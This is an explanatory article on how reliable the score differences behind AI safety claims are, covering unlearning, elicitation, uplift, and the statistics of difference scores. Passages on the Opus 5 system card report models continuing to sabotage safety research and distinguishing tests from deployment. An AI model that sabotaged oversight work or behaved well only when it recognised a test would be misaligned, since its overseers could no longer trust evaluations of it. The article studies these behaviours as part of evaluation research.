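# How reliable are the capability differences used in AI safety claims?

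## What a capability delta is and where safety claims use one

A capability delta is the difference between two measurements of what an AI model, or a person using it, can or will do, each taken under a different condition. A study might compare one model before and after its developer tried to remove some dangerous knowledge, or compare people helped by an AI model with a similar group who had only the internet. AI companies, and the institutes and firms that test their models, use these differences to support safety claims, which are statements that some risk is absent, small or reduced.

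A single score seldom supports a claim like that. If a language model (a program that produces text after training on a very large amount of it) answers 60% of a set of virology questions correctly, nobody can read off from that number whether it would help a stranger make a weapon. The number means more beside a second one, such as the score of an older model already in wide use. So evaluators subtract:

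delta = (score under condition B) − (score under condition A)

Studies estimate the delta from a limited number of questions, runs or people. Each score has its own error, and much of both errors usually remains after one score is subtracted from the other, so the difference can be far less reliable than either score.

### Four kinds of delta and the dangerous error in each

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has specific knowledge. Suppose a model answers 64% of four-option questions on dangerous virology correctly before the change and 27% after it. Guessing would give 25%. The developer concludes that the knowledge is gone and may publish the model for anyone to download. Overstating the effect is the dangerous error here. Although the score fell by 37 points, the model may retain much of the knowledge in a form that differently worded questions or a little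 retraining would bring out.

An elicitation gap is a model's score with the best available prompting, tools or fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples), minus its score in a default test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives an example from ExploitBench, which measures how many of 16 steps a model completes in turning known browser flaws into working attacks. Opus 5 completed 9.62 steps on average in one uninterrupted attempt, and 10.14 when the testing software prompted it to keep trying each time it stopped early. A developer who finds a small gap concludes that the default test already came close to what the model can do. Understating the gap is the harmful error, because a prompt to continue is one weak method and somebody with more time may find a better one. Anthropic calls drawing out a model's full scientific usefulness "a challenging and error-prone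 process even for expert researchers".

Safety-training effects are differences in what a model will do, more than in what it can do. Anthropic tested two versions of Opus 5 on running a simulated social media campaign to depress voter turnout. The version with reduced training against harmful requests earned a median of 23.5 points out of 32, and the fully trained version refused the task. A developer concludes from such a contrast that the released model will decline harmful work it could do. As with unlearning, the contrast may overstate the effect of safety training, because the model may comply when a user rewords the request, or may behave well only when it recognises a test.

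Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with a stated alternative, usually the internet. If 20 of 100 novices complete a laboratory plan with the internet alone, and 26 of another 100 complete it with the internet and an AI model, the uplift is 6 percentage points. The developer concludes that the model adds little to what a would-be attacker already has. The dangerous error is to understate uplift, which could happen simply because the novices had too little practice with the model. The word has no settled meaning. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, found that the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, that the UK's AI institute ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and that OpenAI, when it uses the word at all, means changes between versions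 of a model.

Overstating the effect of unlearning or safety training makes a system look safer than it is, and so does understating an elicitation gap or uplift. Small, noisy studies tend to find little or no difference. This makes it harder for a developer to show that unlearning worked, which requires a large difference, but easier to support a claim that uplift is negligible.

### Error, intervals and power in one small example

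Measurement theory treats any observed score as a true score plus an error. The true score is the average over endless repetitions with new questions, runs and graders. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, traces most of the error to four causes: the wording of the prompt, randomness in the model's answers, disagreement among graders, and which questions happened to be in the test. The chapter also separates reliability from accuracy. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is reliable but inaccurate, and taking more readings will not help. A fixed bias cancels out in a delta if it is equal under both conditions, but often it isn't. For example, a grader that favours long answers will inflate an elicitation gap if the better prompt also makes the answers longer.

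Random error is easier to quantify. If a model answers 104 of 200 questions correctly in a default test (52%) and 120 of 200 with the best known prompt (60%), the measured elicitation gap is 8 points.

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value that endless repetition would give. For a share p of n independent questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 3.5 points for each of the two scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual rule for a difference between separate samples, which is to square the two standard errors, add them, and take the square root of the sum. The standard error of the difference is then 4.9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, and intervals built this way contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. Here the interval is −1.7 to 17.7 points.

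That interval includes zero, so the developer can truthfully write that stronger prompting made no statistically significant difference. But the data also cannot rule out a gap of 17 points, which might put the model over a danger threshold.

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. If the true gap is 8 points, a study with 200 questions under each condition would find a significant result only about 37% of the time. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study would detect with a stated power, usually 80%, and it equals about 2.8 standard errors. For this study it is 14 points, and reducing it to 8 would require about 600 questions under each condition. A paired comparison needs fewer because it measures the change on each question, which cancels out shared difficulty. In Miller's worked example,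 with pairing and no randomness in the answers, 969 questions are enough to detect a difference of 3 points.

Published comparisons often don't account for statistical uncertainty. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such statistics, reports that a 2-point gap between two models on a benchmark of a few thousand questions is frequently within the noise. Error bars, when reported, may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, so the correct intervals would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the printed ones.

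### What the release of Claude Opus 5 rested on

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic published the Opus 5 system card on July 24, 2026. Most of its conclusions compare Opus 5 with three other Anthropic models: Opus 4.8, its direct predecessor; Fable 5, then the company's most capable model on general release; and Mythos 5, a strong model that ordinary users of Anthropic's chat service cannot select.

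| Conclusion about Opus 5 | Main evidence | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It may help people make known chemical or biological weapons, so strict protections apply | Broadly more capable than older models under the same protections; 0.802 and 0.872 on two virology tasks with a bar of 0.80 | Difference, with absolute scores in support |
| It does not cross the threshold for novel weapons | Weaker than Mythos 5 in a protein-design trial | Difference |
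| Its hacking ability lies between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 | Working Firefox exploits in 131 of 250 trials, against 22 and 221 | Difference |
| The risk from its own misaligned actions is very low | Not more capable than Fable 5, and no more worrying in behaviour | Difference |
| It does not cross the threshold for automating AI research | Staff experience; no doubling of the pace of progress | Judgement and a difference over time |
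| It could not run an influence campaign without substantial human direction | Medians of 23.5 and 26.0 out of 32 in two scenarios | Absolute score |
| It rarely helps with plainly harmful requests | 96.34% harmless responses | Absolute score |

Noise can't plausibly explain the difference between the two models' hacking results. The gap between 131 and 221 exploits in 250 trials is 36 percentage points, more than nine times its simple standard error. The trials are not fully independent, because they consist of five attempts at each of 50 starting points, but no reasonable correction for this would remove a gap of that size. It is less clear whether the ranking holds for other kinds of attack. The UK AI Security Institute, whose findings Anthropic reprinted, judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks.

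The conclusion about novel weapons rests on much less evidence. On the automated biology tests, Opus 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5, and sometimes slightly better, so those scores gave no reason to rank it lower. Anthropic ranked it lower on other evidence. In the one experiment it describes in detail, each model had 24 hours and a budget of $10,000 to design 30 proteins that bind to one target but not to a very similar one. Mythos 5 had one run and delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 had two runs, at different effort settings, and delivered 17 unranked designs in one and nothing in the other. Because Mythos 5 had only one run, nobody can estimate how much its results vary. Opus 5 also got stuck in loops of checking its own work. Better prompting or tools might fix that, so part of the difference between the models could be an elicitation gap.

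Anthropic ran no uplift trials on Opus 5, reasoning that the model does not push the frontier of capability. It relied on the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 instead of measuring what people can do with either model, so any mistake in the earlier judgement on Mythos 5 also applies to Opus 5.

The argument about misalignment is similarly that a new model is no riskier than the last because it is no more capable and behaves no worse. Noise makes this claim easier to support, just as it does a claim of negligible uplift. On Anthropic's combined index of capability, Opus 5 scored 162.1 (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3) and Mythos 5 scored 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4). Anthropic correctly calls the two statistically indistinguishable, but intervals that wide leave room for a real difference of several points in either direction. If each new model were riskier than the one before by less than the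 tests can detect, every release would pass and the increases would add up.

Absolute scores can't always replace deltas, because they need a justified threshold. Anthropic names no score on its influence test above which a model could run a campaign alone, so it is hard to tell whether 26 out of 32 is reassuring. For the audit of Opus 5's behaviour, in which AI judges rated about 3,200 simulated investigations per model, the company writes that absolute values are "often difficult to interpret in absolute terms" and that the scores serve mainly to compare models. Thresholds can also stop being useful as models improve. A set of AI research tasks used to serve as a "rule-out" test, because a model that failed them could hardly speed up research by much. Opus 5 beats the top human thresholds on all but two of those tasks, and Anthropic no longer relies on them.

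### Noise, cause and carry-over

A difference between two scores can fail as evidence in three ways. It may be no larger than noise, the intervention may not have caused it, or it may not carry over to the situation the safety claim is about. Kelly and colleagues describe these, in established social science terms, as problems of statistical conclusion validity, internal validity and external validity.

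In a test reported in the Opus 5 card, the UK AI Security Institute placed models partway through a research task in which the record showed them already sabotaging safety work, and counted how often they actively continued the sabotage. Opus 5 did so in 2 of 1,482 samples (0.1%) and Mythos 5 in 13.6%. Noise can't explain this gap, which has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points if Mythos 5 had a similar number of samples.

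The institute's comparison does not show what caused the difference, because the two finished models may differ in much besides their safety training. Mythos 5 also looks like an outlier, since the earlier Mythos Preview continued in 1.7% of cases, and Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in 0.8% each. To attribute a difference to a particular piece of training, a developer would have to test the same model with and without it. Trials with human participants have similar problems. Kelly and colleagues warn of control groups that use AI models against the rules, and of companies that update a model during the study.

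It is also unclear whether the good result would hold outside the test. When the institute asked Opus 5 to distinguish one of its related sabotage tests from real deployment data in paired comparisons, the model was correct 95% of the time. It rarely mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test, but models may act on that suspicion without saying so. The institute therefore said it could not be confident that good behaviour in its tests represents behaviour in deployment.

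A result also fails to carry over when the test measures something other than the skill it names. Kelly and colleagues treat this problem separately, as construct validity. In one Anthropic test of thorough investigation, the right decision is always to leave a suspect machine alone. The older Opus 4.7 outscored Mythos 5 on this test, and Anthropic attributes this to Opus 4.7's general reluctance to act. That reluctance would be a disadvantage if a machine did need shutting down.

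## How measurement error behaves when one score is subtracted from another

Education researchers have argued since the 1950s about the reliability of the difference between two test scores, typically a student's scores before and after a course. Their mathematics applies to capability differences with little change. It shows when a difference is much less reliable than the two scores, and for which uses that matters.

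In classical test theory, the model behind most of the debate, reliability is the share of the variance (the squared standard deviation) in a set of scores that comes from true differences rather than error. Williams and Zimmerman (1996) stress in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?* that reliability is a property of the scores, not of the test, so the same test can give reliable scores in one population and unreliable scores in another. For example, a benchmark that separates small models from large ones very well may barely separate five leading models that all score near the top.

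### The reliability of a difference

Let X be the score before some intervention and Y the score after it, for each of many units. A unit could be a student, a model or a single question. Write s_X and s_Y for the standard deviations of the two scores, R_X and R_Y for their reliabilities, and r for the correlation between them. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, so the observed variance of D = Y − X is:

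s_X² + s_Y² − 2·r·s_X·s_Y

Only part of each test's variance is true variance, namely R_X·s_X² and R_Y·s_Y². The covariance keeps its full size, because independent errors contribute nothing to it. The true variance of D is therefore:

R_X·s_X² + R_Y·s_Y² − 2·r·s_X·s_Y

Dividing the true variance by the observed variance gives the general formula for the reliability of D. If the two scores have equal spread, the standard deviations cancel and a much simpler formula remains:

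reliability of D = (mean of R_X and R_Y − r) / (1 − r)

Suppose both tests have a standard deviation of 10 points, a reliability of 0.90 and a correlation of 0.80. Each test then has a variance of 100, of which 90 is true variance and 10 is error variance, and the covariance is 80. The difference between the scores has a true variance of 90 + 90 − 160 = 20 and an error variance of 10 + 10 = 20, so its reliability is only 0.50. Subtraction removes most of the true variance because units that score high on one test mostly score high on the other, but the error variances add because the errors are uncorrelated.

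Sometimes the two scores share some of their error. Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, call two measurements linked if they share a condition, such as the same observer or the same sitting. In AI evaluation, the same AI grader might score both versions of a model. Shared errors cancel in the subtraction. If the two tests in the example share half of their error variance, the error variance of the difference falls from 20 to 10 and its reliability rises to 0.67. But the shared error also raises the observed correlation to 0.85, and an evaluator who put that number into the simple formula would get a reliability of 0.33, half the correct value.

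### The case against difference scores, and the replies

Lord (1956), in *The Measurement of Growth*, objected to plain subtraction and derived a formula that estimates a student's true gain from both scores. If the two tests have equal spread and equal reliability, the formula moves each observed gain towards the average gain, and moves it further when the difference is less reliable. If the difference has a reliability of 0.50, a student who gained 10 points more than average has an estimated true gain of only 5 points more than average.

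Cronbach and Furby argued that gain scores are rarely useful, however refined. An error in the first score enters the gain with its sign reversed, so a student who was unlucky on the first test will tend to show a spurious improvement. Selecting "fast learners" by raw gain therefore favours people who scored low on the first test. For randomised experiments, they recommended comparing the final scores and using the first score only to adjust for starting level. If the groups were not formed at random, even a sophisticated adjustment may fail to remove pre-existing differences. They concluded that researchers with questions about gains "would ordinarily be better advised to frame their questions in other ways".

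They also pointed out that a test may measure different things on the two occasions. In the studies of physical skill they discuss, early scores depended partly on understanding the instructions, and later scores depended on this much less. Unlearning could cause a similar problem. A model's score before unlearning reflects what it knows, while its score afterwards might partly reflect damage to its ability to follow the answer format.

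Other researchers thought this verdict too harsh. In Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Selected Papers on the Measurement of Change*, John Willett describes a 1983 paper he wrote with Rogosa, which used algebra and a worked example to dispute the "standard myth" that difference scores are "always unreliable". Williams and Zimmerman traced much of the pessimism to textbook examples, which usually assume that scores are equally spread before and after. That is the least favourable case when the two tests are equally reliable. An effective intervention often changes the spread because it affects some units more than others. If the standard deviation in the example doubles from 10 points before to 20 after, with both reliabilities and the correlation unchanged, the reliability of the difference rises from 0.50 to 0.72.

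Textbook tables also tend to vary the reliability of the tests while holding their observed correlation fixed. This is unrealistic, because noisier tests also correlate less. Williams and Zimmerman hold fixed the correlation between the true scores instead. With r_T for that correlation, R for the reliability of both tests, and equal spread, the formula becomes:

reliability of D = R·(1 − r_T) / (1 − R·r_T)

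When the true scores on two tests correlate at 0.20, improving both tests from a reliability of 0.30 to 0.75 raises the reliability of the difference from about 0.25 to 0.70. When the true scores correlate at 0.90, tests with a reliability of 0.90 give a difference with a reliability of only 0.47, and the tests would need a reliability of about 0.96 for the difference to reach 0.70. Before-and-after scores on a single benchmark may well correlate that strongly. Williams and Zimmerman accept that many difference scores are unreliable in practice, but they deny that subtraction by itself makes them unreliable.

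### Average change and differences in change

The formula looks worst when every unit changes by the same amount. In *Commentary on the Commentaries of Collins and Humphreys*, Williams and Zimmerman discuss an example from Collins, one of their critics, in which every person gains exactly the same amount. The true gains then have no variance, so any measurement error makes the reliability of the gains zero. Yet the measurements could be extremely precise, and the data could clearly show that people had improved.

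The reliability of change scores describes how well they distinguish units that changed more from units that changed less, not how well they show that units changed on average. Gu, Emons and Sijtsma (2018), in *Review of Issues About Classical Change Scores*, blame the bad reputation of change scores on a confusion between change within a person and differences between people in how much they change. Cronbach and Furby had already conceded that the difference between the two sample means is the best available estimate of the mean true change.

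A high correlation between the two scores therefore has opposite effects on the two tasks. The table continues the example of two tests, each with a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.90, now with 100 units.

| Correlation between the scores | Reliability of the difference | Standard error of the mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.41 points |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
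| 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 |

As the correlation rises, units keep more of their order and spacing, so their changes become more alike. This makes the units' changes harder to tell apart, but it also makes the estimate of the average change from the same 100 units more precise.

*Unreliability of difference scores* (Overall and Woodward, 1975) pointed out the seemingly odd result that a significance test on differences can be most powerful when the reliability of those differences is zero. *Resolving the Issue of How Reliability is Related to Statistical Power* (Zimmerman and Zumbo, 2015) explains that power depends on the total variance of the differences, while reliability depends on how that total divides into true variance and error. In one of its examples, the true scores on the two tests correlate at 0.60 and each test has an error variance of 1. Raising each test's true variance from 0 to 1.8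 raises the reliability of the difference from 0 to 0.42, but it also increases the variance of the difference from 2.0 to 3.44, so power falls. Reducing error improves both reliability and power, but increasing reliability only by using a more varied set of units does not improve an estimate of the average difference.

Psychologists have met this problem in the Stroop task, where people name the colour of the ink in which a word appears and are slower when the word names a different colour. *Reliability and statistical power* (2026) notes that the effect is easy to demonstrate even in small samples, although a person's score often has low reliability from one session to the next. This pattern takes its name from *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017).

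Reliability matters for averages too. Humphreys and Drasgow (1989), in *Some comments on the relation between reliability and statistical power*, object that the statistical model behind the reassuring result rarely suits psychological data. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (2025) adds that poor reliability weakens comparisons between groups made up of different people. In uplift trials that compare two such groups, erratic grading of participants' laboratory plans increases the scatter within both groups and makes a real uplift easier to miss.

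### What the units are in AI evaluation

Before applying these formulas to an AI system, an evaluator has to decide what takes the place of the student. Stanford AIMS Lab uses models, so a reliable benchmark is one that separates models well. For a capability delta, the units might also be questions, prompts or human participants, and the same dataset can have high reliability for some and low reliability for others.

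Suppose ten unlearning methods, each tried on the same model, lower its score on dangerous questions by 35 points on average. The true reductions and the measurement errors in them each have a standard deviation of 2 points, so the reliability of the measured reductions is 0.50. The average reduction has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so these methods clearly lower the score, but their ranking is much less certain. If the true reductions and the errors follow normal distributions, two methods picked at random will appear in the right order only 75% of the time, compared with 90% if the reliability were 0.90.

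In *The Utilization of Unreliable Difference Scores*, Lord (1958) made this kind of calculation for judgements about individual students and argued that a difference can be quite useful even when its reliability is very low by the usual standards. Being right 75% of the time may be good enough for choosing which method to study next, but it's a weak basis for announcing that one method is the safest.

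Measurement error in deltas also weakens their observed correlations with other measures. A researcher might want to know whether the methods that remove more dangerous knowledge also do more damage to a model's general ability. If the true correlation is 0.60 and the deltas in dangerous knowledge have a reliability of 0.50, the observed correlation will average about 0.42, even if the damage is measured perfectly. With only ten methods, the researcher could easily miss it.

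By contrast, a developer who claims only that one intervention lowers a model's average score needs the standard error of that average, not reliable differences between questions. But safety claims are often stronger. An average fall of 37 points could mean that the model lost some knowledge of every topic, or that it lost nearly everything about most topics and nothing about one. To tell these apart, the developer has to examine changes in particular topics or questions, so the error in each of those changes matters. It also matters for claims about which prompts raise a model's score the most.

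In most randomised uplift trials, each person works either with AI or without it, so no individual has a measured delta. The trial can estimate average uplift, but it cannot identify which people gained the most. Having each person do the task under both conditions would give individual deltas, but practice on the first attempt could affect the second.

Units also come in groups. *Reliability of Difference Scores Obtained from Nested Data* (Karatoprak Ersen, Lee and Yarbrough, 2025) analysed tests taken before and after a teaching programme by 1,517 students in 89 groups at 32 sites. Differences in gain were most reliable for individual students and least reliable for whole sites. An analysis of sites that ignored the students or groups within them understated the error and overstated the reliability. Benchmarks have a similar structure, with several prompts to a question and many questions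 to a topic, so an evaluator who compares deltas across topics could also overstate their reliability by ignoring the questions or prompts within them.

### Testing one unit at a time

Clinical psychologists need to know whether a particular patient has improved, and an average over patients cannot answer that. Their standard tool is the Reliable Change Index, which Jacobson and Truax published in 1991. It compares a patient's change with the error of the questionnaire. *suddengains*, a paper on software for therapy data, gives the formula in three steps:

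standard error of one score = s·√(1 − R)

S_diff = √(2 × (standard error of one score)²)

index = (score after − score before) / S_diff

Here s is the standard deviation of scores in a reference group and R is the reliability of the questionnaire. An index above 1.96 or below -1.96 counts as reliable change, which *The Duration-Adjusted Reliable Change Index*, quoting Jacobson and Truax, describes as "unlikely to occur without actual change". If s is 10 and R is 0.90, S_diff is 4.5 points, and a patient's score has to change by about 8.8 points for the change to count as reliable.

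The index uses the reliability of the test, not of the difference. If all patients improved by 20 points, it would flag nearly all of them, even though their differences in improvement would have a reliability of zero. It does assume that measurement error is the same for everyone, which is a problem when the units are benchmark questions.

### Question-level changes in two pairs of small models

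In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) applied the index to language models, with questions in the place of patients. The 2,000 questions, divided equally among physics, law, psychology and economics, came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with up to ten options per question. Cacioli compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3. Qwen 2.5 has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the other three have 8 billion. Each model answered every question ten times, with some randomness, for 80,000 answers in all. A question's score for each model was the share of the ten answers that were right.

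Across the whole benchmark, 78.7% of questions showed no reliable change for Llama and 72.0% showed none for Qwen. Many of these questions could hardly have shown any change, because both versions of the model got them right every time or wrong every time. Cacioli excluded those questions and classified the rest.

| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 2,000 questions | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
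| Questions left after exclusions | 952 | 652 |
| Reliably improved | 33.7% | 46.9% |
| Reliably worsened | 28.4% | 39.0% |
| No reliable change | 37.9% | 14.1% |
| Median size of a reliable change | 50 points | 90 points |

Gains of 1.6 and 2.8 points are therefore the net result of much larger movements in both directions. After the exclusions, improved questions outnumbered worsened ones by only 51 for Llama and 52 for Qwen. Llama 3.1 did worse than its predecessor in physics and better in the other three subjects, while Qwen 3 did worse in law. Questions that Llama 3 usually got wrong only ever improved, and ones it usually got right only ever worsened. Regression to the mean would also produce this pattern, but Cacioli argues that regression alone would not explain why the losses fell in physics for one family and law for the other.

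For the Llama pair, Cacioli also tested the usual practice of recording one answer per question, with the randomness turned off. This method missed 179 of the 425 questions (42%) that the index classified as changed, and it flagged 329 questions as changed, of which the index classified 83 as unchanged. Those 83 are 25% of the flagged questions but only about 5% of the roughly 1,570 questions that the index classified as unchanged, although Cacioli's abstract gives 25% as the share of unchanged questions that were falsely flagged.

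These error rates are calculated as if the index were correct, but it probably flagged too many questions. Its reliabilities, between 0.966 and 0.996, come from the full benchmark, where many questions scored 0 or 1 with hardly any noise. The resulting S_diff was 0.085 for Llama and 0.055 for Qwen, so a change of two answers out of ten was enough to count as reliable. That threshold is far too lenient for questions with mid-range scores. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, the difference between two sets of ten answers has a standard error of 0.22, and about half of such questions would differ by two or more answers without any real change. Even at a 10% chance of success, about a quarter would. Cacioli calls the single S_diff conservative because an analysis with separate values by difficulty found even more change, but acknowledges that a statistical model designed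 for proportions would handle the uneven noise better.

Cacioli's check against chance doesn't settle whether the changes exceed noise. Cacioli randomly permuted the version labels and used the 95th percentile of the resulting counts as the threshold, which was 229 questions for Llama and 299 for Qwen. Flipping a coin for the direction of each changed question would give almost exactly the same thresholds, but it would leave the number of changed questions the same. If the check worked this way, it could show that improvements outnumber losses, but not that there are more changes than noise would produce. Cacioli reports 306 improvements for Qwen, just above the threshold, and 254 losses, which is below it.

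The Llama counts are also inconsistent. The percentages for the full benchmark imply 426 changed questions, but those for the 952 analysed questions imply 591, and a subset cannot contain more changed questions than the full set. Llama's counts pass the threshold only if the higher total is used.

The sizes of the changes are better evidence. Chance alone would move at most about 4% of questions by five or more answers out of ten, or about 40 of Llama's 952. Even on the lower total, more than 200 moved that far. For Qwen, half of the flagged questions moved by nine answers or more. Much of the movement in both directions is therefore real, although the exact shares in the table are doubtful. It is less clear how far the result extends, because Cacioli tested only two pairs of models, in compressed form and at one randomness setting, and all four are far smaller than current leading models.

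If the pattern does extend to them, it weakens a common argument for releasing a new model. Two models with the same average score, like Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, could still differ considerably on the subjects that matter for a particular danger. To rule that out, an evaluator needs more answers than Cacioli's reliability figures might suggest. Cacioli calculates that three answers per question are enough for a reliability of 0.90, but mainly because the questions differ so much in difficulty. An evaluator would need about 90 answers from each version of the model to detect, with 80% power, that the chance of a correct answer to a single question has risen from 50% to 70%. Averaging over many questions on the same dangerous topic is usually more practical.

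## Sampling noise in the difference between two model scores

Suppose a developer reports that safety training lowered a model's score on dangerous questions by 5 points. That number usually comes from one set of questions, one answer to each question from each model, and one training run. Repeating the comparison with different questions, different answers or another training run would give a different number.

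| Source of noise | What changes in a repetition | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Which questions the test happens to contain | More questions |
| Answers | The model's random choices as it writes | More answers to each question, or more questions |
| Related questions | Which passages, templates or topics the questions come from | More passages, templates or topics |
| Training run | The seed, a random starting number | More training runs |

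### Questions and answers

In 2024 Miller proposed treating a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. The score then estimates a skill, with some noise from the draw. A claim about only these exact questions would have no such noise, but regulators would be concerned with a model's general skill in a subject such as virology.

In this framework, the variance of a score has two parts. One comes from differences between questions in how likely the model is to answer correctly, and the other from randomness in its answer to each question. Asking each question several times and averaging reduces only the second part. If the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, the first part is 1/12 and the second is 1/6. Averaging two answers per question then reduces the total variance by a third, and averaging four reduces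 it by half, but the reduction can never exceed two thirds.

Turning off the model's randomness takes less computation than repeating the questions, but Miller advises against it. In a similar example with true-or-false questions, turning it off rounds every chance of success to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is then the same as with one random answer per question, and repeating the questions no longer reduces it.

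For two models that answer the same N questions, Miller's formula for the minimum detectable effect at 80% power is:

2.8 × √((ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / N)

Here ω² is the variance across questions in the true difference between the models, σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances of their answers to a given question, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per question. Miller's worked example makes an arithmetic error in setting ω² at 1/9, which leads to the figure of 969 questions needed to detect a 3-point difference. The stated variances of 1/12 and correlation of 0.5 give an ω² of 1/12, so about 727 questions are enough. With this correction, increasing the number of answers per question from one to ten on 198 questions lowers the minimum detectable effect from 12.9 to 6.8 points, rather than from 13.2 to 7.5 as Miller reports.

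Miller's numbers are hypothetical, but Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the noise from questions and from answers across more than 100,000 pairs of models. Answer noise was usually larger in paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from questions was typically less than half of the standard error from answers. It was about a sixth for two training runs that started from the same model and were tested on the software tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In that case, averaging 36 answers per task would let researchers detect effects about a quarter the size of those detectable with one answer per task. Comparing a model before and after safety training is similar, because the two versions share most of their training history.

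Whether answer noise or question noise dominates depends on the sampling settings. On a test of code reasoning, answer noise dominated when the models sampled with a lot of randomness and question noise dominated when they sampled with little, while the total noise stayed about the same. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, and the analysis doesn't account for groups of related questions.

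Averaging can also hide a difference that matters for safety. In Wang's example, model A has a 10% chance of solving each question, while model B always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. B's average score is five times A's, but someone who can check answers and keep trying will eventually get every solution from A and only half of them from B.

### The paired difference for right-or-wrong answers

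When each answer is simply right or wrong, the noise in a paired difference depends on how often the two models disagree. Score each question +1 if only the second model gets it right, −1 if only the first does, and 0 otherwise. Let d be the share of questions on which they differ and δ the average of these scores, which is the capability delta. Squaring turns every −1 into +1, so the average square is d. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, and therefore:

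standard error = √((d − δ²) / N)

The model in the earlier example answers 104 of 200 questions correctly in a default test and 120 with the best known prompt. When the two runs are treated as separate samples, the 8-point gap has a standard error of 4.9 points and an interval that includes zero. If the model gained 28 correct answers and lost 12 with the better prompt, d is 0.20, the standard error is 3.1 points, and the interval runs from 1.9 to 14.1. If it instead gained 48 and lost 32, the gap is still 8 points, but d is 0.40 and the interval includes zero again. Cacioli found large movements in both directions between successive models, which likewise raise d without raising the net change.

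The number of paired questions needed for 80% power is 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ², where δ is the difference in accuracy and d is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly. To detect a 3-point difference with d = 0.15, a study needs about 1,300 questions. If each model answered a separate set of questions and accuracy were near 50%, it would need about 4,350 per model. With 100 paired questions and the same d, the smallest difference it could detect with 80% power is about 11 points. Tests of that size are common in specialised fields because expert questions are expensive. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, cite a benchmark of 510 legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to annotate.

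The saving in this example is larger than usual. Wang found that the variance of a paired difference is roughly p(1 − p), where p is the models' accuracy. At 50% accuracy that implies a d of about 0.25 and about 2,170 questions, half as many as each model would need with separate sets. A d of 0.15 at that accuracy requires unusually similar models, which two versions of one model may be. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a similar saving in 40 comparisons among five small open models, where pairing reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15. (Kotawala credits the unpaired formula to Miller, whose sample-size formula is in fact paired.)

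Wang also found that pairing helps less on multiple-choice tests when models score near chance, because their guesses on the same question are only weakly correlated. This applies to an unlearned model whose score has fallen to the guessing rate. The smaller benefit hardly matters when measuring a drop of 37 points, but it does matter when testing whether unlearning has removed the last 3 points above chance.

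Common software makes it easy to plan a study that is half the necessary size. Kotawala gives the example of comparing two models with 65% and 60% accuracy whose answers correlate at 0.30. This comparison needs 1,028 paired questions. Three standard tools return 736 for each of two separate groups, and a user who multiplies that by 1 − 0.30 to account for pairing gets 515. This is too low because it applies the correction to the variance of one score, while the difference includes the variance of both.

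### When a published gap is large enough

Kotawala proposes reporting a resolution ratio with every published comparison. This is the number of questions in the test divided by the number needed to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. A gap with a ratio below 1 is "unresolved". Of the 40 comparisons of small open models, 11 were unresolved. These included every gap of 2 points or less and no gap above 5 points. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, 4 of the 9 gaps between adjacent models in the top ten were unresolved.

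Some of the unresolved gaps may still be real. As Kotawala acknowledges, the ratio for a single pair contains the same information as an ordinary significance test. The ratio reaches 1 when the gap is 2.8 standard errors, but a gap of 1.96 is enough for significance, so a gap that is only just significant has a ratio of about 0.5. The ratio is more useful for planning a study, when it is calculated from the smallest difference that would matter instead of the observed one. A developer who wants to show that a new model is no more dangerous than the last needs enough questions to detect an important increase, whatever gap the study then finds.

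### Groups of related questions

All the sample sizes so far assume independent questions. But test writers often base several questions on one passage, or change the numbers in one template, and a model that fails one of these will tend to fail the others. The usual correction multiplies the variance by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)·ρ

Here m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between scores within a group.

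*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much one small model's score varied across many different selections of 100 school mathematics problems generated from templates. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when each problem came from its own template and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. The correlation within templates was about 0.74. With ten problems per template, this gives a design effect of 7.7, so the 100 problems held about as much information as 13 independent ones. Ordinary 95% intervals stayed the same width regardless of the number of templates, and they contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates and 51% of the time with ten.

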